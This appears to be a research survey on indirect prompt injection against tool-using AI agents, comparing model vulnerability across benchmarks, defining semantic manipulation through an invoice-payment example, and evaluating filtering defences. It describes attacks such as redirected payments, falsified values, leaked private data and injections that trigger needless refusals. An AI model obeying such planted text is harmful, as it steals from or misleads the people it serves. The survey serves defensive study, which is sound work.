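Debenedetti and colleagues tested tool-using agents in the original AgentDojo study in 2024. They reported that models better at following instructions and using tools were also more susceptible to injection, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Some of this trade-off may reflect a difference in ability, because AgentDojo counts an attack as resisted even when the model was too weak to carry it out.

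### Tests across many models in 2026

In the public competition, the largest of the newer studies, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models over three weeks, 8,648 of which succeeded. In most scenarios the attacker had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* compares each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly harder to hijack. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29. This is evidence against a strong positive link between capability and vulnerability, but a modest one is still possible.

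Models with similar GPQA scores could differ widely in how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, so the comparison is imperfect. The study concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

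The study also has a finding that supports the argument. A group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The study suggests that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. That would explain why every model in the competition was vulnerable, but not why some were much more vulnerable than others.

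*INFUSE* found a similarly weak correlation, −0.28, between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That figure covers 16 of the 19 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest. The benchmark also reports both ordinary task completion and attack success for 18 models, including those two. The correlation calculated from these results is about 0.07, or practically zero.

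The OpenAI models illustrate why:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

The step from GPT-5-Nano to GPT-5 seems to support the argument, since the more capable model was hijacked about three times as often. But GPT-5.4 completed as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5 with a lower attack success rate on both measures, although the improvement is much smaller on the code-based count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, but that figure came from runs that stopped early because they hit a spending limit.

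In INFUSE, a model's vulnerability to hijacking correlated more strongly with the number of steps it took on ordinary tasks (about 0.50). Within any one model, however, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised, so it is unclear whether taking more steps made models more vulnerable.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* interprets a smaller comparison as support for the trade-off. It used AgentDojo to test two open models of similar size, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Gemma was less vulnerable but completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted attacks partly because it couldn't follow complex instructions. The study also tested GPT-5, which is far more capable than either. The most effective automated attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B and only 4.7% against GPT-5. Vulnerability therefore rose with capability from Gemma to Qwen,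 then fell at GPT-5. Three models from three developers can't establish how vulnerability changes with capability in general, but they show that the conclusion can depend on which two models a researcher compares.

GPT-5's result also varied with the setting, from 4.7% here to 26.3% in INFUSE. The type of attack may explain part of the difference. In the AgentDojo study, GPT-5 tended to ignore text that claimed authority and told it to drop the user's task, and the attacks that succeeded fitted in with the user's request. In INFUSE, it likewise tended to mistake injected instructions for part of the job. A command line also gives an agent many more ways to carry out an unwanted instruction than AgentDojo's fixed set of tools.

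### Rankers, where size often hurts

The best evidence for the argument comes from models that have no tools. Search engines can use a language model as a ranker, which reads a query and several documents and picks the most relevant. An attacker who controls one document can plant text telling the model to choose that document. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Obeying the attacker takes no more skill than ranking by relevance, because either way the model only has to name a document. Differences in ability should therefore matter less here than in a test that involves tools.

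Larger models were usually easier to sway. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Google's Gemma-3 family. When the model had to choose one document from four and the planted text simply asked it to choose the attacker's, the attack worked this often:

| Gemma-3 model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 8.2% |
| 4 billion | 56.0% |
| 12 billion | 94.3% |
| 27 billion | 94.9% |

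Even here, ability explains part of the pattern. The smallest Gemma model ranked worse than BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. It probably resisted the planted instruction for the same reason it failed to follow the real one. Almost all the increase comes between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, as the models become competent at ranking.

Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family were much more erratic. In one test with a pair of documents, the planted text redefined what counted as relevant. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest model, 3% against the next size up, 8% against the 8-billion-parameter model and over 95% against the two largest.

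Flan-T5, an older family from Google, was an exception. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on its two models succeeded only about 3% of the time on average, and that planted text did almost nothing to harm their rankings. Without attacks, the larger model ranked documents about as well as Gemma-3-4B. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input in both directions before it writes anything, whereas Gemma and Qwen read from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this helps it resist instructions near the end of the text. But Flan-T5 also failed to produce a valid answer when they asked for a complete ranked list. It may be hard to hijack partly because it follows only a narrow range of instructions, too narrow for the accounts assistant's job. That would support the argument that better instruction-following makes a model easier to hijack.

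### Newer models from the same developer

If capability alone determined vulnerability, each new generation of models should be easier to hijack than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also covers Opus 4.8, its less capable predecessor; Sonnet 5, from a less capable class; and Mythos 5, which is stronger than Opus 5 in some areas. The rates below are for models with extended thinking (their reasoning mode) on and without the external safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

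| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% |

The Gray Swan benchmark, named after the security-testing company that ran the public competition, uses 28 newer scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they had worked on several models. Its column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the other columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario.

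Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and was between about three and thirteen times harder to hijack, depending on the test, so the argument is hard to defend as a general law. The four models do not follow the opposite rule either, and a good score on one kind of attack doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates in the browser and coding tests but the highest on the Gray Swan benchmark. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, but the model's 29.7% in the browser test was nearly as bad as Opus 4.8's rate.

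The results also complicate Lan and colleagues' point about reasoning. Extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's hijack rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, researchers replayed attacks that had already worked on other models or on Kimi K2 itself. The version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering was slightly more robust than the version that does not, with hijack rates of 30% and 35%.

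Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the more capable ones were harder to hijack. Anthropic measured attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol barely improved on the previous generation's GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8%. Anthropic tested these models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards.

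Anthropic's results may overstate the size of its gains. The company was testing its own products, and the automated attacker in the coding test had practised on an earlier set of models, which may have made the newest ones look more resistant by comparison. The Gray Swan attacks were also fixed in advance. In the test of browsing agents described earlier, where the attacker could keep revising, the rate for Sonnet 5 was 31%, compared with 0.93% in Anthropic's browser test, though the tasks and the number of attempts also differed.

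Even so, newer models have fairly consistently resisted injection better than older ones. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. Google's models also improved. When the competition's organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of those attacks had been written against the older model and none against the newer one, so the real gap is probably smaller.

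### What is left of the argument

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were at least as capable as the models they replaced and harder to hijack, so the argument fails as a prediction about new generations of models. Developers can evidently improve instruction-following and resistance to injection at the same time, at least against the attacks in these tests. The accounts assistant's developer has no reason to keep an old model in the belief that a less capable one is safer.

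A narrower claim, that larger models are easier to hijack than smaller ones with the same training, has better support among very small models. These models can be too incompetent to carry out an injected instruction, and they lose that accidental protection as they grow. The Gemma rankers fit this account well. Among models that are already competent, the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 was easier to hijack than GPT-5-Nano, but the more capable Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.6 models were harder to hijack than the smaller models in their families. Outsiders don't know whether the models within each of these commercial families received the same training against injection, so these comparisons may not hold training fixed.

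None of these studies isolates the effect of instruction-following ability on hijacking. GPQA and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning, and only Li and colleagues compared robustness with a score for instruction-following. To test the effect properly, researchers would need to train several copies of one base model to follow instructions to different degrees, without any training against injection, and then measure how often each copy obeyed an injected task that all of them could perform. They could then repeat the experiment with instruction-hierarchy training added.

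The version of this claim that holds up best is about exposure. An agent that pays invoices has to read text from strangers and act on some of it, however good its model is. As models improve, fewer attacks fail because the model is too incompetent to carry them out, so protection depends on the model resisting them. In the formula above, the chance of completing the task approaches 1, and the attack success rate approaches the rate at which the model obeys. People also tend to give a capable assistant more authority. A finance office might let a weak model draft payments and a strong one send them, so losses could grow even if the attack success rate fell.

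Even Opus 5, the most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark in July, was hijacked within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In the same set of tests, Anthropic's external safeguards reduced its hijacking rate in the browser from 3.70% to zero, so defences outside the model can still add a good deal of protection.

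## Semantic manipulation: valid actions with the wrong meaning

The accounts assistant's diverted payment and its false report are clear examples of semantic manipulation. Other cases are harder to classify, so the term needs a more exact definition.

### What counts as semantic manipulation

An attack is semantic manipulation when four conditions hold:

1. The action passes every formal rule that the system enforces.
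2. The action is of a kind that the user's task calls for, so the request alone gives no reason for suspicion.
3. The user would have refused the action if they had known the relevant facts.
4. An attacker's text is what made the action wrong.

The table compares it with other things that can go wrong when the assistant handles Harlow Paper's invoice.

| What happens | Example | What it takes to notice |
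|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | A payment with no account number | The schema |
| Forbidden call | A payment above the assistant's limit | A fixed rule about values |
| Visible change of task | An email sending the payroll file to a stranger | The user's request |
| Semantic manipulation | A payment to the attacker's account | Knowing whose account it is |
| Honest error | A payment to an account number that Harlow Paper mistyped | Knowing whose account it is |

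An honest error and an attack can produce the same call, and checking the same fact can reveal both. They differ only in the intent of whoever wrote the number, which the assistant cannot know. A finance office procedure that catches suppliers' typing mistakes will therefore also catch some fraud.

Whether an attack counts as semantic manipulation depends on the system's rules. If the office adds a list of verified supplier accounts, the diverted payment becomes a forbidden call, even though the attack is the same. Evaluations of two systems can therefore report different amounts of semantic manipulation from identical emails.

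Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, similarly distinguish attacks that add, remove or reorder an agent's actions from attacks that keep the actions and change only the arguments or the output. Some real attacks fall in between. In one they describe, a user asked an agent to resolve an issue in a public code repository, and the agent also copied information from private repositories into the change it proposed. The task required proposing a change but not reading private repositories, so a reviewer with the full list of calls could have noticed the attack.

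Other writers use "semantic manipulation" more broadly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* applies the term to emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content that skews an agent's reasoning, regardless of what the agent then does.

### Four hard cases

Suppliers sometimes change banks. If the email about Harlow Paper's new account is genuine, paying the new account is correct and paying the old one is a mistake. The definition gives a clear answer once the office knows whether Harlow Paper really changed accounts, but it isn't a test that software could run before the payment.

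Attributing a false claim to its source makes a manipulated report accurate, provided that the next reader notices the difference between a claim and a fact. For example, "Harlow Paper has changed banks" is false, but "An email received on Tuesday claims that Harlow Paper has changed banks" is true, and the user would probably want to know it.

A biased product ranking is harder to classify because the user has left the choice open. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies agents that choose between two software packages using descriptions written by the packages' publishers. The attacker's description contains a single false statement about the competing package and no instructions. When the agents had to make an installation call, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. This case meets the definition, since the user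 wanted a sound choice and would have objected to one based on a lie. A true but one-sided statement would have been ordinary marketing, and users differ about how much of that they want an agent to discount.

The least settled case is a summary that leaves out a fact. Suppose the attacker's text leads the assistant to leave out of its report the fact that Harlow Paper has already credited part of the invoice. Every sentence in the report is true, so checking for false values would not reveal the omission. All summaries leave things out, so the omission is wrong only if the user needed that fact, and the user may never have said so.

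### Why form alone cannot settle it

The argument that no check on form can stop semantic manipulation takes four steps:

1. A formal check reaches its verdict from the call alone, meaning the tool's name and its arguments.
2. The same call can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A payment to the new account is right if Harlow Paper has moved its account and wrong if a thief made the number up.
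3. Because the call is identical in both situations, the check must give the same verdict in both.
4. It therefore either blocks the honest payment or admits the theft.

A more detailed schema doesn't help when the same call is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because no detail in the call shows who owns the account. A schema can still block calls that are never right. If the office never pays anyone in a foreign currency, a rule against foreign-currency payments blocks some thefts without blocking any legitimate payments.

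Filters that read only the incoming text have the same problem. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a request to send a completed report to a certain address. The same line is text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate request if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed documents called mandates record what the user has authorised. The signatures protect the transaction from changes after signing, but they don't cover the product listings, messages and tool results the agent used to put it together. An attacker who manipulates those can therefore produce a validly signed purchase that the user did not want.

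### What more context can fix

A check can use more information than the call itself. It could record where each value came from, or compare the value with a second source. In many cases this would let it distinguish between two situations that produce the same call, because their histories often differ.

*APEX* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. The user asks an agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces a genuine €100 increase, but an attacker has added text meant to redirect the payment. Before the agent reads the file, the system works out which source may determine each argument. The account number must come from the bank's record of the existing rent payment, and the notice may supply only the increase. The redirected payment fails this check. However, a false increase written into the notice by an attacker would pass, because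 the notice is allowed to set that value.

Such systems typically leave this gap. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, in its design, untrusted content can never widen the set of effects an agent may cause, but notes that it can still influence which permitted effects occur. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tracks the source of each argument separately, so a web page might be allowed to supply the body of an email but not its recipient. It does not cover harmful content inside a permitted field, which would include the false line in the Harlow Paper report.

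A more basic limit is that a record of origin doesn't show whether information is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that its trust labels record only the channel through which information arrived. Software can assign these labels without judging truth, but for the same reason they can't be a complete defence. The model may also misread where data came from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that pass off false data as trusted data while the agent continues the user's task. Defences that held the success rate of injected instructions to 0.7% or less let through up to 50% of these data attacks.

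Louck and colleagues show that an attack can succeed even when several reasonable checks on context all give the right answer. They examined how twelve published defences would handle their case of the false claim about a competitor. Some check whether the text came from an authorised source, and it did. Others check whether untrusted text influenced the decision, but product descriptions are supposed to influence a choice between products. The rest check whether the action serves the user's goal, and installing a package does. With a valid signature attached to the attacker's package, the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases, compared with all 72 without it. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference, because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway. This suggests that careful attribution in the assistant's report may not protect its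 next reader.

Their own solution is to check whether the speaker has standing to make the claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's abandoned, and software can enforce this without knowing whether the claim is true. Removing statements that failed the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The check misses false claims that publishers make about their own products, as well as planted text that changes the criteria for choosing. In the accounts office, a similar rule would stop a stranger from announcing Harlow Paper's new bank details, but not a thief who had taken over Harlow Paper's mailbox, because a supplier has standing to give its own account number.

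A second source helps when it contains evidence against the false claim. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave AI security agents false write-ups about 11 real software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities. It accepted the claims about seven recent ones, where the truth depended on how the software behaved when running, which the agent had no evidence about. It rejected the claim about the remaining one using its own knowledge, although an earlier model had accepted it. Better models can therefore catch more false claims, but they can't make up for missing evidence by reasoning. Retrieving several documents reduced the problem only when at least one of them was correct.

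The office's supplier records would show that Harlow Paper's account number is new, but not whether the supplier had really changed it. To find out, somebody would have to ask Harlow Paper, using contact details that did not come from the email.

### Contextual integrity and the impossibility argument

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) turns this difficulty into a general argument. It starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that the norms of a setting determine whether sharing information is appropriate. For example, a clinic may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

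Five parameters describe each flow of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from sharing information to taking actions, and in the Harlow Paper case they would look like this:

- **Sender:** whoever is really asking for payment to the new account.
- **Receiver:** whoever owns that account.
- **Subject:** the people whose money or data is at stake, here the office and Harlow Paper.
- **Information type:** the kind of action requested, a payment using changed bank details.
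- **Transmission principle:** the condition that makes the action legitimate, such as the user's permission or the supplier's confirmation.

An attacker can falsify any of these. The email might misstate its sender or claim that the finance director has already approved the change. If the claim were true, the payment would be appropriate. An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and manipulate the agent's judgement of whether an action is legitimate, for instance by inventing a harm that will follow if the agent does nothing.

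Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether current defences can handle such claims by building 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral remark about a reply. Two classifiers trained to detect injections could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

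The agents' behaviour was less clear-cut. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. Most of its mistakes therefore came from failing to distinguish a request for a summary from permission to reply, not from the false claim. The SecAlign version of the model, trained to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

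False context became far more effective when an attacking model could revise its emails. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases and the revised ones in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

The impossibility argument goes as follows. An agent checks whatever it can, and some claims remain unverified. Consider two states of the world in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearances and the action is inappropriate. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both:

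```
chance of acting in the attack case      = p
chance of blocking the legitimate case   = 1 - p
sum of the two errors                    = 1
```

At least one of the errors must have a probability of 50% or more. A policy that always acts or always refuses gets one of the two cases wrong every time. This is the same as the argument from form, but applied to everything the agent knows, including its memory and the results of any checks, rather than to the call. Adding context can help the agent distinguish one pair of situations, but the argument still applies to any pair it can't tell apart.

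The proof assumes that such a pair exists, that the attacker can create the misleading appearances, and that people have already decided which action is appropriate in each case. The best objection is to the first assumption. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. If somebody at the office confirms the change with Harlow Paper, the genuine and fraudulent cases no longer look alike, and the theorem doesn't apply.

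Their answer is that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is a plausible prediction about deployments, but the theorem does not prove it. It is more convincing for a research assistant that summarises whatever it finds on the web than for an accounts office. The office needs to verify only a few kinds of claim, most of which somebody can check without much effort, whereas the assistant may encounter claims of any kind.

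Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results also support the objection. In a test where an email thread mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of scenarios. The rate fell to zero when the user stated that external messages needed approval. The agent had lacked information that the user could easily provide.

Some proofs do guarantee security under narrow conditions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked guarantee for an agent that permanently loses its exploitable tools the first time it reads untrusted text. The guarantee covers only certain kinds of attack, and losing the tools leads to the theorem's other error, blocking legitimate actions. For example, an accounts assistant that lost its payment tool when it opened an invoice could not pay that invoice.

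The theorem also allows policies that are imperfect but good. Suppose the office receives 100 notices of changed bank details, 90 genuine and 10 fraudulent, and the assistant can't tell which are which. Each wrong payment loses £4,180, and each wrongly delayed one costs £20 in staff time. Both paying them all and holding them all would produce errors, but holding is clearly better because it would cost £1,800 rather than £41,800.

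OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also recommends limiting the damage on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It compares spotting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It likens the agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because customers will sometimes mislead the worker. However, attackers can also exploit caution, because they may want the agent to do nothing. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted content that makes agents refuse legitimate work.

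### False facts in compliance documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) measured how much better models resist commands than false facts. They had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, including chemical hazard summaries, quality-control reports and customs classifications. Each task had five invented source documents. They tested five types of attack, placing the attacker's text either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt.

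Across 3,000 attacked runs, 65.1% of attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 had by far the lowest average, 10.7%, but its results varied greatly by type:

| Attack type | What the attacker wants | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The model drops an instruction and follows another | 0% |
| Schema break | The output departs from the required structure | 1% |
| Exfiltration | The output reveals protected information | 2% |
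| Suppression | The output omits required information | 5% |
| Falsification | The output contains a false value in place of a true one | 45% |

GPT-4o had a similar weakness, with attack success rates of 30% for override and 100% for falsification. Attacks on the three small open-weight models succeeded more than 83% of the time in most categories, so these models had little resistance to begin with. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because users routinely tell models that a value is wrong and needs changing.

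That explanation also points to a weakness in the study. In half of the runs, the false correction came at the end of the prompt, where a model could reasonably take it for the user's own correction, which it should accept. Attacks of all types worked more often at the end of the prompt (73.2%) than inside the source document (57.0%), and Watson and colleagues don't give Claude's falsification rate for the source document alone. The accounts assistant's attacker can only send email, so that rate would be the relevant one.

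The scoring adds more uncertainty because a program searched each output for text that indicated a successful attack. In one run, Claude kept the correct price and noted that the document contained an attempt to change it to one cent. A search for the false price could count such a warning as a success. The paper is also inconsistent about some details. It lists Claude 4.6 Sonnet among its models but reports results for Claude Sonnet 5, and the design it describes would produce 4,500 attacked runs. The 45% figure may therefore be inexact, but the gap between it and the other four rates is too large to dismiss.

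Such a gap makes an average score hard to interpret, because the score depends on the mix of attacks. Claude's average is 2% over the four types other than falsification, about 11% over all five, and 45% against an attacker who only falsifies values. A benchmark's designers choose the mix, whereas a real attacker can use whichever type works. The types also differ in how easy they are to notice. A document with a broken structure will probably cause an error in the next program that reads it, but one with a false price will not.

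Chang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks contain a narrow mix of attacks. They classified the attacks in nine benchmarks along nine dimensions, such as whether the attack relates to the user's topic and whether it changes actions or only content. Most benchmarks covered a small part of the range, and 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of them. When the researchers generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases to fill some of the gaps, some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original versions.

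## Output filtering

Many injections contain an order unrelated to the user's task, such as one to email the payroll file to a stranger. Output filtering mainly targets these, rather than subtler injections such as a false account number, which looks like ordinary business data. The term covers two defences. A result filter checks what a tool returned before the model reads it, and an action filter checks what the model proposes before the software carries it out.

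### How the two filters work

Suppose the accounts assistant opens an email with Harlow Paper's invoice at the top and the attacker's order about payroll at the bottom. A result filter handles it as follows:

1. The email tool returns the text, and the software holds it back from the model.
2. The software sends the text to the filter, usually together with the user's request.
3. The filter passes the text unchanged, blocks it, removes part of it or adds a warning.
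4. The model reads whatever the filter returns.

If the order gets through and the model obeys it, an action filter offers another chance to stop the attack:

1. The model proposes an email with the payroll file attached.
2. The software holds the call and sends it to the filter, again with the user's request.
3. The filter allows the call, edits it or refuses it.
4. After a refusal, the agent usually receives an explanation and can try something else.

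A filter's input determines what it can catch. A result filter reads the attacker's text, so it can detect a malicious instruction before the model reads it, but if the filter is itself a language model, the text may hijack it too. An action filter can work without reading tool results, which keeps the attacker's text away from it, but then it can't determine where a value such as an account number came from.

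### A simple pair of filters

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a result filter and an action filter, which they call firewalls. Both are language models with a fixed prompt and no special training. The result filter, called the Sanitizer, receives the user's task, the arguments of the call and the tool's result, and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injection. The action filter, called the Minimizer, receives the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any private information the task doesn't need from the arguments.

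These were the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| Trained injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack but lowered benign utility by about nine points. The size of that loss is uncertain because both utility figures have margins of more than five points. Under attack, the Sanitizer raised utility by 19 points because the agent no longer got sidetracked. Adding the Minimizer lowered benign utility by another 16 points and prevented no further attacks in this test. It often removed information that the task needed, as if it had deleted the invoice number from Harlow Paper's payment.

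Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked for the cause of the Sanitizer's losses and found nine tasks that it made less reliable. In seven, the agent made a mistake even though the Sanitizer had kept the necessary information. In the other two, the Sanitizer had deleted something the agent needed.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" across four benchmarks in their abstract, which slightly overstates their results. The Sanitizer reduced attack success from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, which tests agents in long conversations, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool calls. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, down from 68.8%. They attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, since some of the attackers' tools do nothing harmful.

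They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, rather than that two prompts had solved prompt injection, since most of the attacks used fixed phrases and formats that a language model readily recognises. InjecAgent also doesn't measure utility, and on Agent Security Bench an agent could get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool.

A harder test of the Sanitizer used three stages of attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment. The benchmark's own attacks never succeeded. A set of more deceptive attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a model that revised its attacks using feedback raised the total to 30%. The total against PromptArmor, another result filter, was 75.5%. Defences that do well in initial tests commonly fail against stronger attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. They achieved success rates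 above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

### Keeping only the data the task needs

The Sanitizer has to recognise an injection in order to remove it. Yu and colleagues avoid this by having the filter pick out the useful data and discard everything else. Their main module, ParseData, works in three steps:

1. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects, what format the data should have and what values would make sense.
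2. The tool returns its result.
3. A language model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent never receives the rest.

For example, if the accounts assistant looks up Harlow Paper's email address, it might get a whole contact record with a comments field. ParseData would return only the address, so an instruction in the comments would not reach the agent.

This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a module called CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool removes the part of the text that prompted the call.

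The two modules together kept attack success at or below 0.5% on three models, even under the strongest attack tested, but they also reduced how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. Benign utility fell from 62% to 48% for gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 29% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 84% to 45% for qwen3-32b.

CheckTool caused much of the utility loss for qwen3-32b. With ParseData alone, the model had 64% benign utility and an average attack success rate of 0.77%, counting runs without attacks as zero. Giving ParseData the whole conversation as context raised utility to 72% with a similar attack success rate. Adding CheckTool to plain ParseData reduced average attack success to 0.11% but lowered utility by 19 percentage points.

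CheckTool could also delete legitimate payment requests from the invoices the accounts assistant handles. A genuine invoice contains a payment request, so a model that reads it may well try to pay, and CheckTool could then mistake the request for an injection. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning made more mistakes of this kind, removing ordinary data because they took it for a trigger.

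### Asking whether an action serves the task

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, judge instructions and actions by whether they help with the user's request, regardless of whether they look harmful. Their filter covers both tool results and proposed calls:

1. A language model lists the instructions in the user's message. These become the user's goals.
2. It then lists the instructions in each later message, including tool results, and treats proposed tool calls the same way.
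3. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores.
4. A total of zero means that the instruction doesn't serve the task. The software refuses a proposed call with that score and gives the agent feedback. If the instruction is in a tool result, the agent receives the result with a warning attached.

If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, Task Shield should block an attempt to email the payroll file, because the email contributes nothing to that task. The filter is deliberately lenient towards anything with some connection to the task. For example, if the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", the items on the list become legitimate instructions even though a tool returned them. An attacker who could add an item to the list would therefore be hard to stop.

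On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues reduced the success rate of the strongest attack they tested from 47.7% to 2.1%, while utility under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. A later test in *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable, with 4.2% attack success and 54.1% utility for the same type of attack. It used a newer version of AgentDojo with more cases, so it was not an exact replication.

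### What filtering costs in ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues compared their own defence, AgentSentry, with a dozen others. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o. An interruption is any intervention by the defence during a harmless task, whether or not the task then failed.

| Defence | Benign utility | Harmless tasks interrupted | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
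| None | 78% | 0% | 50% | 26% |
| Trained detector | 41% | 65% | 27% | 10% |
| Task Shield | 71% | 23% | 53% | 5% |
| MELON | 57% | 24% | 30% | 1% |
| AttriGuard | 73% | 26% | 72% | 4% |
| AgentSentry | 76% | 2% | 74% | 0% |

The detector, a small classifier that reads only the tool's result, interrupted most harmless tasks and roughly halved the agent's benign utility. Bhagwatkar et al. and Yu et al. also measured heavy losses with trained detectors, so the problem is probably not specific to one test. MELON and AttriGuard both re-run the agent to find what is causing an action. MELON hides the user's request and checks whether the agent still takes the same action, while AttriGuard weakens the influence of the outside text.

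AgentSentry also re-runs the agent without executing the calls it proposes. After each tool result, it uses a model to find passages that contain instructions, removes them and runs the next step again. If the agent still proposes to pay Harlow Paper, the payment goes ahead. If the agent no longer proposes to email the payroll file, AgentSentry attributes that email to the deleted text and lets the agent continue from the cleaned version.

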